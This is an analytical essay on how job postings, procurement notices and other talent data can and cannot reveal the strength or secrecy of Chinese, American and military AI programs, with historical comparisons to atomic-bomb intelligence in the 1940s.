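Applicants need to know roughly what a job involves, so employers disclose details in advertisements that they might leave out of a press release. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, a study for Epoch AI by Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), collected advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and translated passages from them. In one, ByteDance sought an "Inference GPU Performance Optimization Expert" to work on its main system for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. The job called for two pieces of Nvidia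 software: CUDA, for programming Nvidia's chips, and TensorRT-LLM, for running language models on them.

| Detail | What it shows | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA and TensorRT-LLM | ByteDance wanted to improve inference on Nvidia chips | It still relies on them to serve users | How many chips, which models, where they are and who owns them |
| Work on the main inference system | The job was not a side project | Serving costs matter to the company | How efficient the system already is |
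| An open position | ByteDance was advertising for this skill | The team is growing | Whether the hire would replace someone, and whether anyone got the job |

The advertisement is very strong evidence that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips, because a company without them would be unlikely to recruit someone to tune them. It provides almost no evidence about whether ByteDance will soon release a frontier model, because any company with many users wants cheaper inference, whether its next model is good or mediocre.

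ByteDance also advertised for an engineer to work across different types of chip, giving priority to applicants who knew the Chinese brands Ascend and Cambricon. Wu and colleagues treat this as proof that the company is exploring alternatives to Nvidia, but add that postings cannot show how far the company has got. Their best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the first and largest stage of training big models.

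Other postings provide evidence on scale. MiniMax advertised for people to help build its own data centers, and Moonshot for staff to buy cloud computing and data center capacity. But Wu and colleagues found no mention of computing rented abroad in any of the 1,604 postings. Five months later The Business Times reported that Moonshot depended heavily on overseas chips, so the lack of any mention in the postings was a poor guide to the company's most important vulnerability.

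Job locations can show a company's markets and where it recruits. MiniMax had 16 open positions in San Francisco. Across the six companies, 93% of postings with a stated location included Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Shenzhen may be missing from the main hubs only because Tencent, which has its headquarters there, was not among the companies studied.

Experience requirements suggest that Chinese laboratories recruit younger people than American ones. They asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American laboratories, but the calculation counts Chinese campus recruitment as requiring zero years. Among postings that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4. These figures cover only advertised jobs, so they make a laboratory look younger than it is if it finds its senior staff through personal contacts.

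Pay and security requirements are easy to overinterpret. A government security clearance requirement shows that a job may involve classified material, but not what that material is. In March 2026 Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). A foreign analyst who saw only the job title and salary might suspect a weapons project. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its models' defenses before release, and that it names the exact harm in the job title to attract the right candidates (*Help wanted*, 2026).

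Several job postings together can support a much more specific inference than a single posting. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026), Denain and Hutcheson found 15 OpenAI positions for work on a consumer device. One involved a camera for a battery-powered portable product, another involved running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned a custom chip. OpenAI also had 21 openings in chip development, while Anthropic had none.

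### China's AI workforce in 2021

The most detailed study of national demand in China, *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It used postings that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the British company AMPLYFI had collected from four Chinese job boards between April and July 2021. The study used software to sort the jobs by occupation, then searched the technical ones for AI keywords.

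| Group | Postings |
|---|---|
| All jobs | 6,808,298 |
| Technical jobs whose holders could contribute to AI | 955,432 |
| Technical jobs with at least one AI keyword | 58,229 |
| AI jobs with a surveillance keyword | 2,877 |
| AI jobs at military bodies or defense-affiliated universities | 81 |

Three coastal regions accounted for 78% of the AI jobs: the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta in the south, and the area around Beijing. Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing were the leading cities. Suzhou came sixth, although a Chinese index of AI competitiveness ranked it eighteenth. Peterson and colleagues think the city's robotics industry may explain the difference, since 51% of Suzhou's AI postings mentioned robotics, compared with 34% nationally.

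Shandong had 33 universities offering an AI degree, more than any other province, but only 1,048 AI job postings. Henan had 24 such universities and 392 postings. Graduates in both provinces may have to move to the three main regions for work, so the number of AI graduates a province produces can be a poor guide to the strength of its own AI industry.

The researchers looked for postings by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and by 13 defense-affiliated universities on a US trade blacklist. They found only two PLA jobs, both at an institute in Nanjing that works on drones and combat simulation. One was for an engineer to write software that detects and tracks objects in video, and the other was for a drone airframe designer.

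Nine of the universities had posted the other 79 jobs, but only six of those jobs were at a main campus. Beihang University, which is in Beijing, advertised 30 jobs, all of them outside the city, so anyone monitoring only its Beijing campus would have missed them. Fourteen were at its research institute in Kunming, half of them in a center for unmanned systems. Seven of the 79 jobs were lectureships, which are a better indicator of future strength than of present strength.

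These numbers are too small to measure military demand, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the PLA recruits through specialized job boards, university fairs and internal channels. Their search also found no AI jobs at the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons and surely wanted AI specialists.

The surveillance count, by contrast, probably includes many jobs unrelated to policing. Facial recognition appeared in 1,057 of the postings and speech recognition in 708, and both have ordinary commercial uses. Only 58 postings named one of the state's surveillance programs. The researchers did not claim that the other employers were working for the state.

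The study covers four months, so it could not show whether demand was growing. It also provides little information about senior staff. CSET's earlier summary of the same data, *China's AI Workforce*, notes that most of the 6.8 million jobs were for people with up to about five years' experience, and that more experienced candidates might find work in other ways.

Newer research relies less on counting postings and more on reading them alongside other records. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, combines job postings with procurement documents, company filings and tests of language models to study censorship and surveillance in China. Unlike a keyword such as "facial recognition", a contract with a police force can show who a product is for. Wu and colleagues' study of six companies covers far fewer jobs than CSET's, but nearly all are at organizations that could plausibly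 build a frontier model.

### Why more postings need not mean a stronger program

Most job postings that ask for AI skills are not for jobs building AI. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) found that over half of the postings requesting such skills in 2024 were outside computing. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained software to read the duties in each American posting and pick out jobs that contribute directly to developing AI systems. They found 331,445 such postings in 2025, about 0.8% of the total. The AI Index's figures imply nearly a million AI postings in the United States that year, so only about a third were for jobs developing AI.

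The number of AI job postings depends more on how AI jobs are defined than on any plausible error in the data. For 2010 to early 2026, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 1.6 million AI development postings, while CSET's older definition, based on occupation alone, gave 80 million. In a test on 108 postings, the newer method found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs but wrongly included seven others. AI development jobs are much rarer in the full data than in that test, so false matches could make up a larger share of the national count.

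Even 331,445 is far too broad a count for judging a frontier program, since it includes people who build AI features into ordinary software. Judging from Denain and Hutcheson's figures, OpenAI had roughly 700 open positions in March 2026. That is less than 0.1% of a year's American AI postings, so the company could double its recruitment without visibly changing the national share.

Even on a laboratory's own careers page, growth in the total number of openings may reflect hiring for sales rather than research. Denain and Hutcheson found that research accounted for only 7% of open positions at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. Sales and related work accounted for 28% and 31%, up from 18% and 17% a year earlier.

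The most valuable researchers may be recruited without a job posting. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic poaching engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and rivals using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements to keep theirs. Lin Fan, Maimai's chief executive, says that in China, specialists in the underlying technology know one another through papers, open-source projects and former employers, so a company that persuades one to join may gain access to a whole group. Ordinary recruitment channels have difficulty reaching such people, so data from those channels will miss them.

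The number of postings also differs from the number of jobs. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. Lightcast itself describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing". Changes in wording add noise. In *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, Magrini (2025) writes for Lightcast that some employers use AI buzzwords without a clear meaning, while others consider AI skills too common to mention. Employers that retrain existing staff may not post any openings.

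A shortage can look exactly like growth. If employers post jobs at a steady rate,

open postings = new postings per month × average months open.

The number of open job postings can rise because jobs take longer to fill, even if hiring is no faster. A laboratory that posts 100 jobs a month and fills each in six weeks has 150 open at any time. If suitable candidates become scarce and each job takes three months to fill, it will have 300. Counting only new postings reduces this problem but does not remove it, because Lightcast counts a repeated advertisement as new after 60 days. In Lightcast's example, an employer that posted the same job every day for a year would add six to the total.

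In Zhaopin's figures for 2026, vacancies for AI product managers rose 88%, which suggests expansion. Demand for AI engineers in the car industry was 8.2 times the supply, which suggests that many of those jobs will stay open. A fall in postings is also ambiguous, because a company may have run out of money, filled its jobs or given some of the work to AI.

### Whether postings come before hiring and results

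Job postings are among the fastest talent data to collect, but that does not mean they predict anything. The AI Index reports posting shares and hiring rates but does not test whether one leads the other. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that 519,000 people in the United States develop AI, assuming that in each occupation AI developers make up the same share of workers as they do of postings. They say nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs, so even the link between postings and employment at a single date is partly assumed.

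Maimai's rankings allow a rough comparison of AI job postings with hiring. From January to July 2026, ByteDance ranked first in both new AI postings and net arrivals of AI staff. Alibaba ranked second in arrivals but was not among the top four for postings. Ant Group ranked third in postings but was not among the top five for arrivals. Both rankings cover the same months, so they cannot show a delay between advertising and hiring.

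The evidence from individual companies is only anecdotal. LinkUp, which sells job-postings data, describes OpenAI hiring aggressively after a $40 billion funding round in *This Week in Jobs Data*, but the funding was the earlier sign. LinkUp also says that hiring at the genetic-testing company 23andMe collapsed before the company went bankrupt, but adds that the listings had closely followed the share price. Investors watching the price would have had much the same warning.

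None of this establishes a lead time for a country, either from postings to hiring or from postings to better models. A basic test for hiring would fit

H(t + k) = a + b × P(t) + c × H(t),

where P is the number of relevant postings, H is the number of people hired, t is the month and k is the delay in months. If b is clearly above zero when k is six, postings add information about hiring six months ahead, beyond what current hiring already reveals. Testing whether they predict national strength would require replacing later hiring with a measure of the country's best models.

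Such a test could easily make postings look like a better indicator than they were. When Lightcast added "Generative AI Agents" as a skill in January 2025, it could identify the term in all its old data. An analyst who tested the current archive would therefore be using labels that nobody was tracking when the older postings appeared. To avoid this, the analyst would need copies of the postings and the skill lists as they stood on each date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings by OpenAI and Anthropic, which could support a test for those two companies. A test for China would need a similar archive of Chinese postings and independent records of whom the companies hired.

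## Recruitment by defense-linked institutions

Peterson and colleagues found that very little of the Chinese military's hiring appears on commercial job sites. However, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes a surprising amount on its own recruitment site.

### Where Chinese military hiring appears

The PLA fills many technical posts with civilians, called *wenzhi*. *2026年军队文职人员公开招考公告*, a notice from the political department of the Central Military Commission (中央军委政治工作部), which commands the armed forces, sets the rules for the latest intake. Applications opened on November 3, 2025, the written exam followed on December 14, and final approvals began in May 2026. For some posts, people with doctorates can skip the exam, as can those with master's degrees in science, engineering or medicine from leading universities. Before approving a candidate, the military posts their name, sex, exam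 number and intended job online for five working days.

An analyst who saved those lists every year would have a record of named people entering named military jobs, which most talent data lack. The analyst would still have trouble telling which of several researchers with the same name had joined. The lists would also underrepresent people with long careers abroad. 中央军委政治工作部's *2026年军队文职人员公开招考报考指南*, the guide for applicants, lets graduates of foreign universities apply but bars anyone with recorded links to foreign groups or people "of complex political background".

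Military universities recruit officers separately. In September 2026, the National University of Defense Technology (国防科技大学, 2026) advertised 11 officer posts, each for one person with a doctorate. Six accept computer scientists, including two at its electronic warfare college and two at a test and training base in Xi'an. None of the listings includes the term AI, so a keyword search would find nothing, although some of the six posts may well involve it. Counting every computing post as an AI post, however, would overstate AI hiring. For example, the military's audit office (中央军委审计署) planned to hire about 130 civilians in 2026, and its computing graduates audit accounts and maintain the audit software.

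Military institutes also advertise through civilian universities. In May 2026 Sichuan University's careers site carried 军事科学院系统工程研究院's *孔雀蓝期待你的加入* (2026), a flyer from a systems engineering institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. It lists eight units, identified only by number, that are all seeking people with doctorates. Six want computer scientists, and one of those also wants textile engineers and food scientists, which suggests work on uniforms and rations. According to the flyer, seven years have passed since the institute was founded in 2017, so the text is probably from 2024. An analyst who used the posting date would therefore probably date the demand about two years too late.

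Arms makers also recruit on campus, and universities report where their graduates went. Joint laboratories are another sign of a connection between arms makers and universities, though the laboratories' names can be misleading. Harbin Engineering University lists 59 research institutes, including a laboratory for "cognitive artificial intelligence", but that laboratory does not appear in the military AI contracts discussed below.

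### Graduates who join arms makers

The best-known study of this recruitment is CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* (2020), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein. They examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities and found that state-owned defense companies had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of them. Three-quarters of these graduates came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of engineering universities that includes Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. If all seven are among the 29, they supplied an average of about 640 graduates each, and the other 22 supplied about 70 each. The companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

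The study is good evidence of where the arms industry gets its engineers, but the 6,000 graduates it counts come from all subjects, and the total does not show how many worked on AI. The count also leaves out people who joined the industry later in their careers. A new edition should be feasible, because Chinese universities were still publishing employment reports in early 2025, according to *Grads drive local economic development* (Zhao, 2025).

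*The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024) finds that the Seven Sons report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees both civilian and defense industries. The ministry funds them and has a large say in choosing their leaders. CSET had originally placed them under the state's defense industry agency but corrected its study in March 2024. Shanghai Jiao Tong University was one of the original seven in 1961 but no longer belongs to the group.

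### Contracts for AI work

A military can also pay an outside team instead of hiring its own, which leaves traces in procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the AI contracts and identify the winners, and checked a subset by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes drones, virtual reality and logistics systems.

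The study identified 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had started after 2010. The state-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging $747,340, compared with $170,048 for the newer companies and $161,438 for universities and research institutes.

The Seven Sons won 114 contracts, about a quarter of the 423 that went to universities and research institutes. Their share of the military's academic AI contracts is much smaller than their share of the graduates whom arms makers hire. The two shares cover different activities, since the hiring study includes people such as aircraft engineers and the contract study does not. But an analyst who watched only the Seven Sons would miss most of the academic teams that the PLA pays for AI work. Shanghai Jiao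 Tong, which left the group long ago, won 15 contracts, more than either Harbin Engineering University (10) or Nanjing University of Science and Technology (9), which are current members.

Awards rose 20%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though McFaul and colleagues report the increase as 16%. They could not compare full years because a set of notices from early 2023 is missing. The data also exclude classified contracts. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, which uses similar records, cautions that an award does not prove the supplier delivered anything.

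### Rating universities

ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker, launched in 2019, rates universities by the risk that their military and security links pose to foreign partners. ASPI expanded it to more than 180 institutions in September 2025, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025). ASPI says it added about 20 institutions, updated more than 60 profiles and covered the Chinese Academy of Sciences in detail. A later update on Iran, The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, found little joint research between Chinese and Iranian institutions and advised examining each university's record rather than relying on "headline-level conclusions".

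The contracts McFaul and colleagues examined provide a partial test of ASPI's ratings from before the expansion. Of the 51 universities that had won at least two AI contracts, ASPI rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and eight were not in the tracker. Screening out only the universities rated high or very high risk would have missed the other 22.

| University | ASPI risk rating | PLA AI contracts, 2023–24 |
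|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Very high | 33 |
| Tsinghua | Very high | 7 |
| Beijing Jiaotong | Medium | 7 |
| East China Normal | Low | 5 |
| Nankai | Low | 3 |
| Beijing University of Technology | Not listed | 3 |

This test does not measure false alarms, which would require knowing how many highly rated universities won no contracts. It is also slightly unfair to ASPI, whose ratings cover nuclear research, espionage and many other subjects besides AI.

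### American military recruitment

Chinese analysts can find plenty of public information on how US defense institutions obtain AI expertise. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. A month later the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The national laboratories use outside AI as well as hiring their own staff. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons.

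Hiring campaigns multiplied in 2026. The Air Force approved a plan in April to recruit and keep AI specialists, according to The Defense Post's *US Air Force Ramps Up AI Talent With New Hiring Blitz*. The Army's AI integration center invited research proposals, due July 31, in a call shared by DEFTECH, a North Carolina defense technology office. In the same month, the Pentagon was promoting War Force, a campaign for software engineers. The campaign seeks hundreds of people to deploy technologies including frontier AI, according to *Pentagon Campaign Seeks Engineers for Defense AI and Software Modernization*.

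The Pentagon's War Force campaign to hire AI engineers is weak evidence of rapid growth. It was meant to fill some of the gaps left by the loss of nearly 100,000 civilian workers in two years, and the jobs last two years at most, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *‘War Force’ Pushes for Hiring AI Engineers* (2026).

### How job advertisements exposed a hacking unit

Investigators have used recruitment data to expose at least one secret state program. In January 2020, Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that publishes the identities of Chinese state hackers, began looking for hacking companies in the island province of Hainan. The group had already linked hackers in three other parts of China to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and had noticed a common pattern in which an intelligence officer worked through a company that employed the hackers.

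Intrusion Truth's investigation began with job advertisements from a little-known business, Hainan Xiandun Technology Development. It searched for similar advertisements and found a network of 13 companies. They described themselves and their vacancies in almost the same words, shared office addresses, gave overlapping contact details, and had hardly any online presence except to recruit. They claimed to work on defending networks, but many of the skills they asked for were more useful for breaking into them. One company's address was the library of Hainan University, and the contact details led to a professor there who had served in the PLA. Intrusion Truth concluded that the companies were fronts for APT40, a hacking group that security firms had been following for years.

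In July 2021 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three officers of the Hainan State Security Department and a hacker. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had set up Hainan Xiandun as a front company, and that staff at a Hainan university had helped to run it by handling pay, benefits and a mailing address. The accused have not stood trial, so these remain allegations, but they match the main points that Intrusion Truth published eighteen months earlier.

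The method worked because two unconnected firms may both want a programmer who knows Linux, but they are very unlikely to share a telephone number, an office and whole paragraphs of text. Someone who had to hire dozens of people through companies with no reputation had lazily copied the same advertisement. The search also had a starting point, because victims had found the intrusions and security firms had traced some of the activity to Hainan. Nobody outside Intrusion Truth knows whether it found the network through the advertisements, or learned of it from a confidential source and then used the advertisements as evidence it could publish.

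A secret AI program would be harder to detect from its hiring than a state hacking operation run through front companies. Training a model leaves no victims to call in investigators. Thousands of ordinary companies want the same skills, whereas a company with no products that recruits people to break into networks stands out. The state would also have little need for front companies, since a real university or laboratory could hire the same researchers without attracting attention.

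Another weakness is that the advertisements gave no useful warning, although they were excellent evidence of who was responsible. The indictment dates the hacking campaign from 2011, so the advertisements identified the unit about nine years after it began work.

### Adoption, a civilian partner or a frontier project

Military recruitment of AI staff has at least three possible explanations. The armed forces may be learning to use existing AI, paying a civilian laboratory for research, or building their own frontier model. Only the last would be direct evidence of a hidden frontier program.

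Adoption is the most common explanation. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* uses procurement documents to show that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek's models, though some powerful institutions remain skeptical of their value. Such documents are strong evidence that the PLA wants to use language models, but weak evidence that the company itself works for the PLA, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models without its help.

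A paid contract is much better evidence that a civilian institution works with the military. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong published a study of how AI could direct weapons in automated "kill webs" at sea. Six days later, according to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin 2025), the military announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice. Together, the study and the contract identify the institution, the subject and the customer. They do not show that the rest of this large university does military work, and the study came out too soon before the announcement to give much useful warning.

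Links between companies can be harder to see. The most successful of the newer companies in McFaul and colleagues' data is iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. A search for contracts under iFlytek's name could therefore miss the connection, which was still documented only in the ownership records.

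In September 2024 a team at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences advertised for three AI engineers, at 160,000 to 400,000 yuan a year (about $22,000 to $56,000), and four software developers, preferably with experience of large models. The engineers would build and maintain tests for AI systems (军事科学院, 2024). The team also checked where code came from and looked for security flaws. The small number of engineers, their modest pay and their focus on testing suggest that the PLA expects to buy or adopt AI and wants to know whether it works, rather than build a rival to DeepSeek.

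The contracts are also far too small to pay for training a frontier model. The average contract for a university or research institute would buy four of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at about $37,500 each. The contracts with published values total $535.5 million, enough for about 14,000 chips if the PLA had bought nothing else in two years, while leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands. About a quarter of the notices list no value, and a classified project would not appear at all. The public record is therefore good evidence that the PLA was not openly commissioning a frontier model, but it provides very little evidence about whether it was doing so in secret.

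American job advertisements can be misread in the same way. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, advertised for a *Chief AI Architect* to build infrastructure "to train and serve models at scale". The architect probably adapts and runs models for military users, which makes the job a sign of adoption rather than of a government laboratory that competes with OpenAI. The Pentagon has been buying that capability from companies. On September 1, 2026, the Air Force Personnel Center announced that versions of ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI system. DefenseScoop reports that a GenAI.mil task force has been teaching sailors to build AI agents.

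### Loose criteria and wrongful suspicion

The number of defense links an analyst finds depends heavily on how the analyst defines them. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) reports that American organizations had published scientific papers with more than 50 "PLA-affiliated" research institutes, a category that includes military bodies, state-owned arms makers and the Seven Sons. Strider's companion report on Britain (2025) uses the same category and also finds more than 50 institutes. Strider sells this kind of analysis to companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

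The papers are real and anyone can check them, so Strider's financial interest is no reason to dismiss them. The label is the problem, because a PLA institute takes orders from the armed forces, whereas the Seven Sons answer to a ministry with both civilian and military duties, and they teach and study many subjects. Murphy thinks working with them carries a heightened risk, but that the decision to do so should depend on the project, the people and the field. ASPI also has a financial interest, since it now charges for access to its tracker.

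Political reports use similarly wide categories. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* counts more than 700 Pentagon-supported publications that involved partners in China's "defense research and industrial base". Its examples include the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an enormous organization that does research in most fields of science. The committee's *From Ph.D. to PLA* criticizes American universities for admitting thousands of Chinese students a year with "academic ties" to the military and the arms industry. Fedasiuk and Weinstein themselves concluded that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have at least some connection to the defense industry, so having studied at a connected university barely distinguishes one Chinese scientist from another.

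Even a much better test would mostly flag innocent people, because very few researchers are hiding military work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 researchers are doing so, and a screening rule flags nine of them along with 5% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 18, far higher than most talent data can provide. But the rule would flag about 509 people, and about 500 of them would not be hiding military work.

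In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that soon also targeted academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese affiliations. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a connection with Beijing University of Technology. The jury could not reach a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021 over affiliations missing from a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose them. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022.

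Beijing University of Technology later appeared in the contract data with three military AI projects. This does not implicate Hu, who once worked there, but an analyst could easily draw false conclusions about a person from facts about a former employer.

Military ties are hard to define. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped cases against five Chinese researchers, including a machine learning student at Indiana University, whom they had accused of concealing links to the PLA. The visa form had asked whether applicants had ever served in the military, and a draft FBI analysis had questioned whether the wording was clear to medical scientists at Chinese military universities. According to the systems engineering institute's flyer, *wenzhi* staff are part of the military's personnel but are not in military service, so someone in such a post could truthfully answer no on the form while working for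 the PLA.

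## What a state can hide or fake

Compute data are harder for a government to hide or fake than talent data, because withdrawing a job advertisement costs nothing, while disguising a large data center is expensive. A government that wants secrecy badly enough will still pay for the disguise. Talent is harder to hide than chips in one respect, because people can talk about their work.

### Signals and indices

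As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, the political scientist's book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) separates signals, which a state can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices, which are hard to fake because faking them would take too many resources or because they are too closely tied to what the state really is. A minister's speech about leading the world in AI is a signal, while the heat from a working data center is an index because chips cannot run without producing it.

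Yarhi-Milo gives the usual argument for ignoring cheap talk. States with good and bad intentions are equally likely to take an action that costs nothing, so it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is 1. An action counts as costly if the state spends a lot that it can't recover, or severely limits what it can do later.

Evidence that takes many resources to produce can still be false if the deception is valuable enough. In 1944 the Allies dropped two bombs at Calais for every one at Normandy, and nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais after the Normandy landings, waiting for an invasion that never came. A similar deception about AI would be much cheaper. Epoch AI treats moving fans as a sign that a data center is working, so a state that knew this could run the fans over empty racks. It would have to pay for the building and the cooling equipment,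 but not for the chips.

Faking a strong program and hiding one are different tasks, and the same kind of evidence can resist one much better than the other.

| Evidence | Faking strength | Hiding strength |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Almost free | Free, by recruiting privately |
| Career profiles | Cheap, though an invented engineer needs a believable past | Easy to delete, but data firms may keep old copies |
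| Lists of recruits and program budgets | Cheap to inflate | Free, by no longer publishing them |
| Papers at leading conferences | Hard, because reviewers have to accept the work | Easy to withhold, though the silence may be noticeable |
| Visas and border records | Hard, when a foreign government keeps them | Hard to hide the journey, easy to hide its purpose |
| Announced data centers | Cheap | Free, by saying nothing |
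| Chip makers' sales records | Hard without the seller's help | Possible through smuggling, shell companies or domestic chips |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Expensive | Expensive, and harder as the site grows |
| Released models | Very hard | Free, by keeping the model private |

Most talent data are reasonably reliable evidence that a country has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. For example, a good paper is strong evidence that its authors can do the work, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a country's researchers can't. Job advertisements are not reliable evidence of either a minimum or a maximum level of ability.

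Hiding compute takes more effort. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ways to do it in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A state could put a data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention. It could buy through shell companies, make its own chips so that none cross a border, or use older ones. It could also spread the chips over many smaller sites. These measures all add expense or reduce performance, which is why compute data are more reliable. But chip smuggling into China shows that sales records can already miss an enormous amount of computing power when smugglers conceal who is buying, even if nobody hides the buildings.

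Whether a company is likely to understate or overstate its strength depends on its motive. A Chinese company that uses banned chips has good reason to understate its computing power, while a start-up raising money anywhere has reason to overstate its staff and its plans. Analysts who assume that every rival is hiding its strength will overestimate the companies that exaggerate.

### The silence of 1942

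The best-known case of detecting a secret program from missing publications concerns the atomic bomb. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Soviet work on nuclear fission stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, but Flyorov was sure it should resume. According to the physicist Rudolf Peierls's review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov found that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one.

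Flyorov was right, but the silence began before there was a bomb project of any size. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, that a group around Leo Szilard tried in the spring of 1939 to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists accepted, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused. The dispute, which Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*, ran into 1940. President Roosevelt did not tell his science adviser to go ahead and explore a bomb until October 1941. A reader who noticed the silence at the end of 1940 and inferred a huge secret program would have been wrong, because the silence then mainly reflected physicists' fear of helping Germany. Physicists also kept writing papers during the silence. *Physical Review* published many of the withheld ones in April 1946, including those on the discovery of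 plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

Soviet physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, but because most of them had gone into ordinary war work. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, but the war prevented their paper from being published. An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a secret Soviet bomb project, although the work had practically stopped.

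Popular accounts exaggerate what the letter achieved. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly started a bomb program in response, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether he ever saw the letter. On September 28, 1942, five months after Flyorov wrote, Stalin signed the order for a research project. Soviet intelligence had by then obtained much better evidence.

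That evidence came from insiders, and Flyorov could not have found it in the journals. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that a Soviet spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the report of Britain's MAUD committee reached Moscow the next month. The committee estimated that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that a bomb was perhaps two or three years away.

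Yet Soviet officials did nothing with the report for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, apparently suspected a trap because the material was too good. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge of the project, finally saw it in late 1942 and judged that very good physicists had written it. Fear of deception can do as much damage as deception, and in this case it delayed the use of an accurate report.

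### Germany's physicists and the Alsos mission

The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany, whose scientists made it look extremely dangerous. German chemists had discovered fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's most famous physicists, had stayed in the country. Refugee scientists in Britain and America knew these people personally and feared that Hitler would get a bomb first.

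The German nuclear program's equipment and budgets would have given a better picture. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, says that the Nazis were in no rush to use fission research, and that Heisenberg envied the Americans their cyclotrons, the machines then used to study atomic nuclei. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked in 1942 what a bomb would need, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious.

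The United States corrected its estimate through the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies through Europe, seizing papers and questioning scientists. The mission captured the German project's internal reports, which were so secret that their authors could not keep copies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, which indicated that Germany did not have a bomb and was not close to one.

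Even this did not persuade everyone. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, had seemed convinced since late 1944 that Germany had no atomic weapons program. But in a letter from mid-March 1945, weeks before Germany surrendered, mission member Gerard Kuiper still worried about German explosives that might decide the war. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a compilation that takes German bomb work more seriously than most historians do, reproduces the letter.

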